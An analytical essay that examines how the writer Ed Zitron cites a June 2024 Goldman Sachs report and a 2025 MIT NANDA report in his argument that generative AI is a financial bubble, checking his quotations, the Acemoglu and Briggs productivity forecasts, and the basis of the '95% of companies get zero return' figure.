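# Ed Zitron's use of Goldman Sachs, MIT and other skeptical AI studies

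## Zitron's argument and the evidence behind it before June 2024

Ed Zitron is a British writer and podcaster who argues that generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, is a financial bubble. He mostly targets the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. He says the industry has spent far more on this software than it can ever earn back, and must collapse. The best-known outside research he cites in support is a Goldman Sachs report from June 2024 and an MIT-branded report from 2025. The MIT-branded report is the source of the often-repeated figure that 95% of companies got no return from AI.

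Zitron writes a newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, and hosts a podcast, Better Offline, which he makes with iHeartRadio and Cool Zone Media. The newsletter had about 49,250 subscribers at the end of 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Thank You*. It had more than 80,000 by January 2026, according to a Guardian interview by Rose (2026), *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, and about 115,000 by August, according to *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron is also a former games journalist and the chief executive of EZPR, a media relations firm, according to his *About Where's Your Ed At*. He told Rose that he had only a few public relations clients left and none in AI, and the newsletter and podcast are now his business.

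### The bubble thesis

Rose splits the argument in two: whether the technology works, and whether the finances do. To set it against research it helps to cut finer, because a study can bear out one part and leave the rest untouched. There are five claims:

1. Companies make little use of generative AI in their ordinary work.
2. Where they do use it, it adds little to revenue or profit.
3. The cost of running the models will not fall far enough to change this.
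4. The models have stopped improving in ways that matter.
5. Revenue therefore cannot cover the spending.

In *Godot Isn't Making it*, Zitron gives February 2024 as the date of the complaint that generative AI had no "killer apps" and could not justify its valuations, and March as the date of the claim that it had peaked. By that summer, he had all five in one article, *Pop Culture*.

Most of the other claims depend on the claim about progress. Investors in 2024 were paying for what the models might become, so that year's low use and thin returns count against that bet only if the models stay roughly as they are. The last claim can be true even if all the others are false. Kelsey Piper uses the dot-com boom to make this point in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an April 2026 critique in The Argument. She notes that the internet became bigger than its promoters imagined, yet Pets.com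 still failed. The level of AI use therefore can't prove or refute the bubble thesis.

Zitron was wrong about AI progress. Piper notes that, by almost every measure, AI improved much faster between 2024 and 2026 than in the two years before. In January 2026, Zitron still told Rose that the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", though by August he conceded that they could do more than they used to.

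Cost is harder to settle. Piper puts the price of GPT-4-level performance at about a thousandth of what it was when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Zitron told Rose in reply that newer models use more computing power on each request, as if petrol got a little cheaper while every journey got 250 miles longer. He is right that the bill per task can rise while the price per unit of computation falls, but this doesn't establish his stronger claim that every user loses the company money. Piper cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, which found that OpenAI made money on serving its GPT-5 model but not enough to recover the cost of training it before the next model replaced it. A sceptic could build a decent case on that finding, though a narrower one than Zitron's.

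### What he had in March 2024

Zitron set out the early version of the argument in *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, published on 18 March 2024. The article opens with a Wall Street Journal interview in which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, could not or would not say what videos the company had used to train Sora, its video generator. Zitron makes a great deal of her answer, but it is evidence about her candour or the legal advice she was given, and has little bearing on whether anyone would buy the product.

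The commercial evidence is better. Zitron took much of it from companies' earnings calls and a story in The Information, a technology news site. Salesforce's finance chief had told investors that the company was "not factoring in material contribution" from its AI products in its forecast for the coming financial year. Adobe's shares had slid because its AI tools were not bringing in meaningful revenue. ServiceNow had presented generative AI as a real contributor to its results, but its finance chief told The Information that in revenue terms "it's not going to be huge". KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, had bought 47,000 subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, at a steep discount to the $30 monthly list price, so that it could answer clients' questions about AI. When it bought them, it had not worked out what its staff got from them.

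These statements deserve some weight because a finance chief with AI products to sell has an incentive to promote them. An admission that they aren't bringing in money is therefore stronger evidence than an outsider's hunch. The KPMG purchase is also a reason not to treat sales as evidence of use, or use as evidence of value. But most of the companies on the list were selling AI, and a seller's weak revenue is only indirect evidence of what buyers gain. The forecasts also covered a year at most, so they were equally consistent with a technology that would never be profitable and one that was still at an early stage.

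Zitron looked for counterexamples and reported one. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, estimated that its AI support bot would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million, and Zitron correctly pointed out that this was an estimate, not money already earned. He was less careful elsewhere in the article, where he supported his claim of low use by saying he had met exactly one person in the past year who used ChatGPT, a writer looking for synonyms.

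He also argued that if AI could do people's jobs, many unscrupulous firms would already be replacing workers at scale, and they were not. The argument has some force, since firms do look for savings. But it assumes that firms would recognise a new tool's worth and reorganise around it within about sixteen months of ChatGPT's launch, and large companies are often slower than that even with more routine software.

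Zitron had the least evidence for the claim his argument depended on most, that progress had "unquestionably slowed". He based it on an admission by OpenAI that GPT-4 might be worse at some tasks, the models' tendency to state falsehoods with confidence (hallucinations), and executives' vague answers about the future. In *Are We at Peak AI*, an April 2024 episode of Better Offline, he made the same case through "four intractable problems". He also said AI had three quarters to prove itself "before the apocalypse comes", which put the deadline at about the end of 2024. In November 2026, Zitron (2026) wrote in *Premium* that the bubble "is yet to burst", though he thought it was well on its way.

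The article gave a reasonable description of the software business in early 2024, and Piper says that a bubble seemed plausible to her too at the time. But it offered almost no evidence for its forecast, and earnings calls could not provide that evidence.

### Why he leans on institutions

Zitron has no formal training in economics or computer science and told Rose that he had "learned basically everything from the ground up". This doesn't make him wrong, but it gives readers little reason to accept his unsupported claims about productivity growth or the limits of neural networks. Citing a well-known institution gives those claims the authority he lacks.

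Data was also scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and did not have to publish accounts. The hyperscalers, giant cloud-computing firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, did not state how much of their revenue came from AI. Outsiders who wanted to compare income with spending had to work from leaks and other people's estimates.

In *Pop Culture*, Zitron argues that Goldman Sachs's doubts must be serious because the bank cares about nobody's feelings unless there is profit in it and would happily hype anything that made money. This resembles the legal reasoning that a statement against the speaker's own interest is more believable than one that serves it. The weak point is that he treats doubts published by the bank as the bank's own opinion, when banks publish analysts who disagree with one another, sometimes in the same document.

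Others then borrow this authority by citing Zitron. Dan Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, writes that people cite Zitron as the man who "looked at the numbers", so that their own claims seem to have numbers behind them. Luu, a programmer, is a harsh critic of Zitron, and he quotes a harsher one, Juho Snellman, who says Zitron often implies something very different from what is in the sources he links to. That charge is too broad to accept or reject as a whole, so it has to be checked study by study.

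### From business case to fraud

The studies' importance to Zitron's argument has changed over time. Piper compared his articles from 2024 and 2025 with those from 2026. She found that the earlier ones make an economic case that companies barely use AI, that it adds little, and that investors will run out of patience, while the later ones rely heavily on allegations of fraud. When OpenAI announced revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, Zitron compared the company to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. He wrote that he didn't "have proof" but would bet that OpenAI was counting free usage as sales. Piper considers the change "basically an admission" that the economic case no longer works.

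In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, an article from May, Zitron (2026) objects that Anthropic was about to report its first operating profit in the same quarter in which SpaceX was giving it a temporary discount on computing power, though he "wouldn't say this is cooking the books". He also doubted leaked revenue figures of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a projected $10.9 billion for the second, because they fitted badly with a sworn statement by Anthropic's finance chief that the company had earned "exceeding $5 billion to date".

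Five months later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish its accounts. The press reports collected by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, give revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, slightly more than the total of the leaked figures, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. These figures weakened Zitron's doubts about revenue. His doubts about profit held up better, since the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year and showed a profit, of $1.6 billion, only on its own adjusted measure. The filing also did not resolve his broadest worry, because Anthropic has promised to spend close to a trillion dollars on computing.

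Zitron still cited institutional sources. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026), written two days after the filing, opens with a long quotation from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who finds "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". A few paragraphs later, Zitron accuses Anthropic of misleading investors on a scale never before seen in a share offering.

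The two arguments use studies differently, though. In the business case, research on companies' returns supports the premise that customers gain nothing and will therefore stop paying. In the fraud case, the same research can only make large revenues look suspicious, because a productivity study can't uncover false accounts. Once a company has reported those revenues in filings under securities law, they become some evidence that customers think they are getting something, although customers in a boom can overpay. Piper adds a separate objection, that the studies Zitron still cites tested much weaker models. The strength of that objection depends on the details of each study.

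### Four kinds of evidence

The outside research addresses the earlier claims about use, value, cost and progress, but none of it compares the industry's revenue with its spending. It consists of analysts' opinions, economists' models, surveys of companies and randomised trials.

An analyst's opinion shows that an informed person has doubts, and it can supply reasons worth checking, but it adds little once those reasons fail. In March 2024 Zitron quoted an analyst at Gartner, a research firm, who had told Amazon's cloud sales staff that generative AI was "at the peak of the hype cycle". Zitron inferred that the technology was close to its end. In the hype cycle, which is Gartner's own model, a slump follows the peak, and the technologies that survive then enter a long period of ordinary productive use. The remark is therefore a reason to expect disappointment, but not to conclude that generative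 AI is worthless.

Economists' models calculate results from assumptions. Zitron uses the example of a May 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who expected AI to bring only limited gains in American productivity. In a simple model of this type, the economist estimates what share of the economy's costs lies in tasks that AI can do, and multiplies it by the saving on those tasks. If the share is 4% and the saving is 25%, the gain is 1%. Doubling the share doubles the gain. Such a model is a good check on wild forecasts because the forecaster has to name the tasks. But it can't be used to predict which tasks AI will be able to do in five years, since the economist has to assume that at the start.

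Zitron cites a survey figure of about 5% of companies using generative AI in regular production in the spring of 2024. If the sample resembled the companies it was meant to represent, the figure directly supports the claim that companies were making little use of the technology at that time. It doesn't predict use a year later or show whether the other 95% held back because the tools were poor or because nobody had got round to them. The result also depends on how the question was worded, since a firm whose employees use ChatGPT on their own accounts might truthfully answer no.

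Only a randomised trial can show that the tool *caused* a difference. It assigns the tool to people or tasks at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The result applies only to those people, those tasks and that version of the software. Zitron cited an experiment by Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who solved business problems with GPT-4 did 23% worse than those without it, even after a warning about the model's limits. He offered it as support for the statement that where AI had replaced workers, the results were "pretty terrible". But the experiment compared consultants who had GPT-4 with consultants who did not, and did not test how GPT-4 would do a consultant's job alone.

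## The Goldman Sachs report of June 2024

On 25 June 2024, Allison Nathan and Jenny Grimberg of Goldman Sachs's research division published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* They asked economists, market analysts and an energy executive whether the roughly $1 trillion that companies planned to spend on AI in the coming years would ever pay off. The editors said on the front page that the contributors disagreed. They listed two sceptics, Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and three more optimistic Goldman Sachs employees, the economist Joseph Briggs and the technology analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan.

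### Covello and his colleagues

Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, made the argument that Zitron would quote most. He asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the internet was a cheap substitute for something expensive from the start, since Amazon could undercut Barnes & Noble by not running shops, whereas AI was a very expensive substitute for low-paid work. Goldman had tried using AI to update the historical data in its company models, and it was faster than a person but cost six times as much.

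He also doubted that the price would fall far enough. He argued that chips became cheaper in the past because rivals such as AMD forced Intel to compete, but Nvidia, which makes the chips that run AI, had no such rival. He also argued that if AI saved a company money, its competitors would save the same amount, so nobody's profit margin would grow. He guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months.

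Covello nevertheless told investors to keep their shares in chip makers, utilities and the big cloud companies. He reasoned that the spending would continue whether or not it made sense, and that bubbles can take a long time to burst.

Rangan answered the point about cost by noting that a Sun Microsystems server cost $64,000 in 1997, and that within three years the same capability cost a fiftieth as much. He thought that in every computing boom, infrastructure comes first and applications come last. Sheridan added that technology companies were spending about as much, relative to their revenue, as in earlier booms. Neither claimed that AI had a "killer application" yet. Sheridan said he could become more worried if widely used consumer products did not emerge within 6 to 18 months, which is close to Covello's deadline.

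Brian Janous, a former vice-president of energy at Microsoft, said that American utilities had seen hardly any growth in demand for almost two decades and that new power projects were waiting 40 to 70 months to connect to the grid. He expected a painful decade of shortages, though "on balance" he was optimistic that the country would cope. His evidence bears on how fast AI can grow. It gives little support to the argument that nobody wants AI, because the shortage he feared came from companies asking for more power than the grid could deliver. Those companies could still have been wrong about how much their customers wanted AI.

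### Two forecasts from one method

Acemoglu and Briggs used similar methods to forecast AI's effect on the American economy over ten years, but got very different answers.

| | Acemoglu | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI automates | 4.6% | 25% |
| New tasks, and workers moving to new jobs | left out | included |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.53% | 9.2% |
| Gain in GDP by 2034 | 0.9% | 6.1% |

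Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the journal version of his May 2024 paper, calculates the gain from a version of Hulten's theorem, the result that justifies multiplying the share of tasks by the saving on them. He fills in the numbers as follows:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
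2. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. 19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. Wages are only part of what a task costs, so this comes to about 14.4% of the total cost. 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.
4. Some of the tasks are hard for AI to learn, and the saving on them is smaller. Allowing for this brings the gain down to 0.53%.

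The GDP figure is higher, at 0.9%, because companies that automate also invest in more equipment.

The 23% matters most. If companies found it profitable to automate every exposed task and nothing else changed, the 0.66% would rise to about 2.9%. The 23% also has the weakest basis of the inputs, since Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The economics of installing a vision system may not carry over to a chatbot that a company can pay for by the request.

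Briggs broke down the gap of 8.7 percentage points between the two productivity forecasts. About 4.3 points come from the share of tasks that companies can profitably automate, and another 2.4 from new tasks and from workers moving into new jobs. The two men's different estimates of how many tasks AI could affect in the first place account for only 0.3. (The inputs multiply one another, so the size of each piece depends on the order of the calculation. Briggs averaged two orders.)

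Part of the disagreement is about timing. For his 9.2%, Briggs assumes that companies have fully adopted AI, and he was "very sympathetic" to the view that many tasks might not be worth automating even within ten years. His 6.1% for GDP allows for slow adoption, so the GDP row is the fairer comparison. Acemoglu told Nathan that the forecasts differed more over timing than over what the technology could ultimately do.

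Other economists have objected to the inputs. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different ones into the same formula and reached very different conclusions, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison published by MIT's Stone Center, where Acemoglu is a faculty director. The formula may well be sound, but the 0.53% forecast is only as reliable as the 23% figure used to produce it, which nobody had measured for language models.

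Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put it at about 0.55% over the next decade in June 2026. In October, in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", though he worried that the labs were building a distorted kind of intelligence. Two and a half years is too short to refute a ten-year forecast. Still, the share of tasks that AI can do profitably ought to rise as it gets cheaper and better, so Acemoglu needs to give new reasons for keeping nearly the same estimate.

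### Zitron's version

In *Pop Culture*, published on 8 July 2024, Zitron called the report some of the most damning writing on generative AI he had ever seen. He gave page numbers for the main interviews. His summary of Covello's argument is mostly accurate, but he was much less careful with the other contributors.

Zitron presented Acemoglu's opinion as the bank's. He wrote that "Goldman remarks" that the productivity benefits are likely to be limited, but Acemoglu said this, in an interview printed with a notice that his views were not necessarily those of Goldman Sachs. Zitron then quoted a sentence saying that the gains would be much smaller than "many forecasters expect". In the report, the words "including Goldman Sachs" come between "forecasters" and "expect". Zitron dropped them without marking the cut, so his readers could not see from the quotation that the bank was one of the optimists.

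Zitron mentioned Briggs only to dismiss him. He said that Briggs's forecast relied "entirely" on displaced workers finding jobs in other fields, but new jobs and new tasks together account for only 2.4 of the 8.7 points. He also wrote that Briggs suggested recent advances foreshadow a superintelligence. Briggs was describing other people's studies there, and he called their forecasts premature.

Zitron left out Rangan and Sheridan, along with Covello's advice to stay invested. He had read that advice, because he quoted from the same sentence. Covello cited the cloud companies' "incremental revenue" from AI as a reason to own their shares, but Zitron used the phrase to show how little they would earn.

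Zitron similarly omits Janous's optimistic conclusion and gets a date wrong by a decade. Janous said that the cloud companies' data centres had grown to a few gigawatts by the end of the 2010s, but Zitron wrote "by 2030". Zitron also wrote that utilities would have to spend nearly 40% more to keep up with demand from companies like Google and Microsoft. But Carly Davenport, the Goldman analyst who made that forecast, attributed only 0.9 of the 2.4 percentage points of yearly growth in electricity demand to data centres.

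Zitron made several claims that were much stronger than Covello's. Covello thought AI was unlikely to raise the revenue of companies outside the technology industry. Zitron wrote that generative AI "isn't making anybody any money" and was "not generating any revenue", though the same article gives OpenAI's revenue as $3.4 billion a year. Covello thought there might be fewer uses for AI than investors expected, while Zitron said there was no great demand for it and "no path to it existing". Covello struggled to believe that the technology would ever reason well enough to replace people, and Zitron said it was peaking or had already peaked. He also wrote that Covello was "being optimistic" in the 12-to-18-month guess.

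Zitron wasn't the only one to treat the report as the bank's verdict. 404 Media's *Goldman Sachs* had a headline attributing to the bank the view that AI is overhyped, wildly expensive and unreliable, and it directed readers to Zitron's article. In *Goldman Sachs Is Wrong About AI (Why AI Isn't A Bubble)*, an episode of the podcast The AI Daily Brief, Whittemore replied that the report "isn't nearly as negative as people are presenting it". He was right, but the episode's title also mistakenly treats the report as the bank's verdict.

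### Does it matter that a bank said it?

Zitron infers that a bank's doubts count for more because it profits from hype, and this inference has some merit. Investment banks earn fees when companies raise money, and AI companies were going to raise a lot.

But the inference only works for someone who had a reason to keep quiet. Acemoglu had no such reason, since he is a university professor and had published the same estimate the month before he repeated it to Goldman's clients. The inference doesn't apply to the bank as an institution either, because its own economists were forecasting a gain in GDP nearly seven times as large as his.

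Even Covello wasn't saying anything very awkward for his employer. A research department sells analysis to investors, some of whom want to hear the case against a popular trade, and he still recommended holding the companies that were profiting from the boom. Zitron would have had much stronger support from a banker who called AI a bubble and recommended selling Nvidia.

One can also argue that Goldman had a motive to encourage doubt about AI. The American Vandal's *Not Smart Enough To Make Employees Smarter*, a newsletter article about the report and education, presumes that Goldman had placed bets that would pay off if AI shares fell. The article offers no evidence for this. But if the bank could have gained from either hype or doubt, we can't infer anything from its supposed reluctance.

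Other parts of the firm were still optimistic about AI. In a Goldman Sachs interview published soon after the report, two of the bank's fund managers discussed their recent meetings with 20 technology companies. One of them, Brook Dane, said, "Our confidence continues to increase that this technology cycle is real."

The best defence of Zitron is that Goldman encouraged his reading of the report. The editors chose the subtitle and opened with Acemoglu's interview, and TheWrap judged that the bank "knew exactly what it was doing". The editors themselves wrote that the spending had "little to show for it so far", and Goldman Sachs repeated the statement on the report's web page. The optimists also made significant concessions. Dane said that if AI ended up doing only coding and customer service, "we're massively overspending on this".

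Zitron could have made the strong and true claim that nobody in the report, sceptic or optimist, could yet point to returns that justified spending a trillion dollars. Covello's long record of spotting downturns at chip companies before other analysts did, which Zitron mentioned in passing, was also a better reason to trust him than the bank's name.

### The claims in 2026

Covello and Zitron were both wrong about cost. The precedent Rangan cited was a fiftyfold fall in three years, and the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in roughly the same time, according to the estimate in The Argument mentioned earlier. Covello was right that the chip makers would keep their profits, but that did not stop the price of a given capability from falling.

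The claim that there was no revenue and no demand has proved even less accurate. About 30% of Fortune 500 companies now have contracts with one of the leading AI start-ups, according to The Argument. Covello himself says the companies that make the models are the fastest-growing by sales in the history of corporate America. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was almost ten times the yearly figure Zitron gave for OpenAI in *Pop Culture*, and about $17 billion of it came in the third quarter.

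Such revenue may still not cover the spending. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year was only about 4% of its revenue, which does not suggest that it loses money on every customer. But its trillion-dollar computing commitments amount to more than a dozen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company has to keep growing very fast to afford them, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it will.

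Covello had guessed that enthusiasm might fade if important uses failed to appear within 12 to 18 months, a period that ended at the close of 2025. By then, AI agents for coding had become one such use. George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, dates their takeoff to the end of that year. Enthusiasm didn't fade either. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast recorded in May, Nathan reminded Covello that he had once said 18 months to two years and was now asking for another two. He replied that the market was giving AI "a long leash", which was understandable given the technology's progress.

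Covello began that conversation with his mistakes. Consumers had adopted AI far more than he expected. He had also predicted that the cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares lagged the market for long, but the shares lagged and the companies spent more. He said the technology had made "incredible progress". By the logic Zitron applied to the bank, these admissions deserve extra weight, because Covello had good reason to defend his best-known report.

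He has become, if anything, more sceptical about the economics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*, quotes him as saying that companies are in many ways losing more on AI than they were two years ago. In Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026), he calls it "unprecedented and unsustainable" that almost all the profit goes to the chip makers. His explanation has changed, though. In 2024 he said that the technology was nowhere near good enough for basic tasks such as summarising. He now says that companies are held back by badly organised data and the cost of sending simple jobs to expensive models, rather than by the models' ability.

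In 2024 Covello also rejected the idea that AI would be the most important invention of people's lifetimes. In Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (August 2026), he thought it could be one of the most transformative. His 2024 investment advice turned out well, since chip shares have beaten the market. He now prefers the cloud companies because he doubts that the chip makers can keep prospering while their customers lose money.

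The rest of the bank is still divided in much the same way. Lee firmly believes in AI, but he expects it to cost $7 trillion or $8 trillion in total. He thinks AI would have to create new kinds of business to pay that back, because taking over existing industries' profits would not be enough. Briggs's team now estimates how much companies are investing in AI, and he warns on a Goldman Sachs page that some of the assumptions are hard to verify. Janous's concern still looks well founded. Data centres use over 4% of American electricity, according to Lichtenberg, and some government projections put their share at 12% by 2028. Davenport had expected 8% by 2030.

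Covello's current view therefore gives some support to a narrower version of Zitron's argument, that the technology works and customers want it, but most of the companies paying for it have yet to profit. Part of Covello's evidence for that last point is an MIT study that Zitron also often cites, so Goldman and MIT are not fully independent sources on it.

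## The MIT NANDA report of 2025 and the 95% figure

The MIT study that Covello and Zitron both cite is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a 26-page report dated July 2025. Its summary opens with the claim that companies have invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Fortune covered the report on 18 August, and within days people were saying MIT had shown that 95% of AI pilots were failing, but the report's data support neither that claim nor the one about zero return.

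### The authors and their method

Two of the report's four authors, professor Ramesh Raskar and postdoctoral researcher Pradyumna Chari, worked at the MIT Media Lab. The lead author, Aditya Challapally, works at Microsoft on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The fourth, Chris Pease, founded a start-up that develops agents. These details come from Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, who recorded a critique of the report in February. All four have ties to Project NANDA, which builds infrastructure to let agents from different companies find one another and work together.

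Between January and June 2025 the authors reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and collected survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They don't name the organisations or explain how they chose them. The only reviewer they list is Chari, one of the authors.

The public projects can't provide a failure rate, because companies tend to announce the projects they are proud of. The report attributes its deployment figures to "individual interviews", so they probably come mostly from the 52 organisations.

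The Fortune article that made the report famous, Estrada (2025), *MIT report*, described a much bigger study, with 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. Estrada had interviewed Challapally, but nothing in the report matches those numbers. The article still gave them in June 2026.

### Three meanings of 5%

The authors use 5% for three different things:

1. The share of organisations that get any return from generative AI.
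2. The share of "integrated AI pilots" that are "extracting millions in value".
3. The share of organisations that have successfully put a task-specific tool into use, meaning one built or bought for a particular business process.

A pilot that saves a company $200,000 a year produces a return, but not one in the millions. A company can also profit from ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions without having a task-specific tool. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others, and the MIT NANDA report gives figures only for the claim about task-specific tools.

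| Share of all organisations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of pilots | 80% | 25% |

The 95% figure counts organisations that never piloted a task-specific tool as failures, and they make up four in five of the total. Wiblin compares this to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date. Among the organisations that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded, as the last row shows.

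"The GenAI Divide" calculates the success rate correctly for chatbots, dividing successes by pilots to get about 83% (the rounded figures give 80%). For task-specific tools, however, it divides successes by all organizations, including those that never ran a pilot, and reports a "95% failure rate". Dividing by pilots would have given a failure rate of 75%.

Neither number is reliable. If the figures rest on the 52 interviews, 20% is about ten organisations and 5% is two or three. Three successes out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%, and three out of ten pilots give one of roughly 7% to 65%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume the organisations were a random sample.

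*How 95% escaped into the world* (2026), an essay tracing the figure's history, puts the success rate among pilots at 10% to 40%. Its author got that range by asking several language models, and the ordinary calculation doesn't justify a range that precise.

The report also contradicts itself. It states that only 5% of custom tools reach production, but later that tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. Any combination of those two rates would fall between 33% and 67%. A table on the same page labels the same numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different measure. Estrada added another error by writing that in-house tools succeed a third as often as bought ones, when 33% is about half of 67%.

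### What counted as success

The MIT NANDA report counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". According to the report, returns were measured six months after the pilot.

Wiblin calls this bar "insanely high", since large software projects often take years to affect profits. He is right that six months is short, and the authors concede that it may understate success. But the bar is also low in one respect, because a user's remark was enough to meet it, with no accounts required. Wiblin also says that a project that merely broke even would count as a failure. That isn't quite right, because a marked gain in productivity counted as success regardless of profit.

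The definition undermines the claim of "zero return", because a tool can fall short of a marked and sustained impact and still return something. Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, made this point the week the story spread, in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025). He also noticed that the report's questionnaire asked executives whether they had seen measurable returns from any use of generative AI. The answers would have directly supported or refuted the headline, but Project NANDA never published them. Werbach wanted it to release the data if it stood by the claims. If not, he wrote, "it should retract the report".

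### How it became "the MIT study"

Project NANDA's link to the report soon led to a form that asked readers for their details. Werbach filled it in and received nothing. Wiblin says the report wasn't publicly available when the Fortune story took off. That seems slightly too strong, because *How 95% escaped into the world* cites Internet Archive records of a copy on MIT's website from 18 August to 16 September. Still, many people who repeated the number can't have read the report.

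Wiblin says the study also helped trigger a fall in the Nasdaq, the American share index dominated by technology companies. It is hard to tell how much the study contributed, because other bad news for AI came out at about the same time, including a report that Meta was considering shrinking its AI division.

MIT has since distanced itself from the report. Its head of media relations, Kimberly Allen, wrote in December 2025 that MIT investigators had been involved but that this was "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". The findings could still be true, but they shouldn't gain credibility from the university's name, which is a large part of why anyone had heard of them.

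### How Zitron used it

Zitron put the study near the top of *How to Argue With an AI Booster*, a 16,000-word guide published on Where's Your Ed At in August 2025. He found the PDF, mentioned that a form had replaced the original link, and gave readers a working link. He deserves credit for this because it let them check his claims.

Zitron began with Fortune's version, that 95% of pilots were failing. He then wrote that the report was "actually grimmer than Fortune made it sound", because the report said that 95% of organisations were getting zero return. He had noticed that the two claims were different, but he took the harsher one without asking whether the data supported it. He told his readers nothing about the sample, the definition of success or the report's stated limitations.

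Zitron asks such questions elsewhere in the same article. He complains that OpenAI has never defined a "weekly active user". He also traces a famous story, in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a human worker online, to the original write-up and finds that a researcher had been copying and pasting the model's messages. He says this took him "five whole minutes". He could have checked the 95% figure just as quickly, because the table of pilots shows that most of the organizations in the 95% had never run one.

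Zitron most admired the report's list of "Five Myths About GenAI in the Enterprise", which he copied out in full. From it he concluded that generative AI "isn't transforming anything" and "isn't replacing anyone". But the report described clear signs of disruption in technology and media. It also said that, at companies where AI was working, layoffs had affected between 5% and 20% of customer support and administrative processing work. Zitron's conclusion is not a fair summary of these job losses, which the list fairly described as "limited layoffs".

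Zitron mainly uses the study later in the article, when he responds to OpenAI's announcement of its first month with $1 billion in revenue. He argues that growth will eventually slow because the customers aren't seeing returns. Seven months later, OpenAI's monthly revenue had doubled, so the study was a poor guide to what the customers would do next.

Zitron also opened *AI Bubble 2027*, an article from around the same time, with the zero-return claim. The guide to arguing with boosters contains no correction and no reply to Werbach or the other critics.

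### The tools that people did use

Directly below its list of myths, the MIT NANDA report says that workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. According to the report, "AI is already transforming work, just not through official channels". Zitron didn't mention this finding, although Fortune (2025) ran a separate story about it the day after Estrada's.

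If this finding also rests on the 52 organisations, it is still less fragile than the 5% figure. At least 47 of the 52 would need to have workers using AI, which gives an interval of about 79% to 97%. This is evidence against the claim that companies make little use of generative AI in their ordinary work, unless the claim covers only AI tools that companies buy themselves.

The MIT NANDA report argues that chatbots mainly make individuals more productive and do little for company profits. Wiblin finds this baffling, since faster workers ought to let a company sell more or hire fewer people. He has a point, but saving an hour of work raises profit only if the company benefits from the extra time, and an employee who secretly uses a private ChatGPT account may just finish early.

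One interviewee was a lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. She kept going back to ChatGPT, at $20 a month, because its drafts were better. Her case is awkward for Zitron because the tool that failed came from a vendor that claimed to use the same underlying technology, while the product she preferred was OpenAI's own. A report full of such cases is bad news for companies that resell AI models in expensive products, but less obviously bad for the companies that make the models. A sceptic could fairly reply that $20 subscriptions won't pay for a trillion dollars of computing.

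### Why the pilots stalled

"The GenAI Divide" attributes the failures to a "learning gap", and people disagree about what that means. According to Estrada, Challapally said that both the tools and the organisations needed to learn. Zitron said the fault was in the products, and called it a mistake to read the gap as something that companies could "learn [their] way out of".

On this he is closer to the text than some of his opponents. The authors write that most systems don't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time. Those are defects in software. When BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) explained that the technology itself wasn't holding companies back, and then that the systems "can't remember", it repeated a confusion that is already in the report. (Zitron's quotation is careless all the same. The authors wrote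 of a "fundamental learning gap", and he dropped the word "learning" without marking the cut, in a paragraph about what the learning gap was.)

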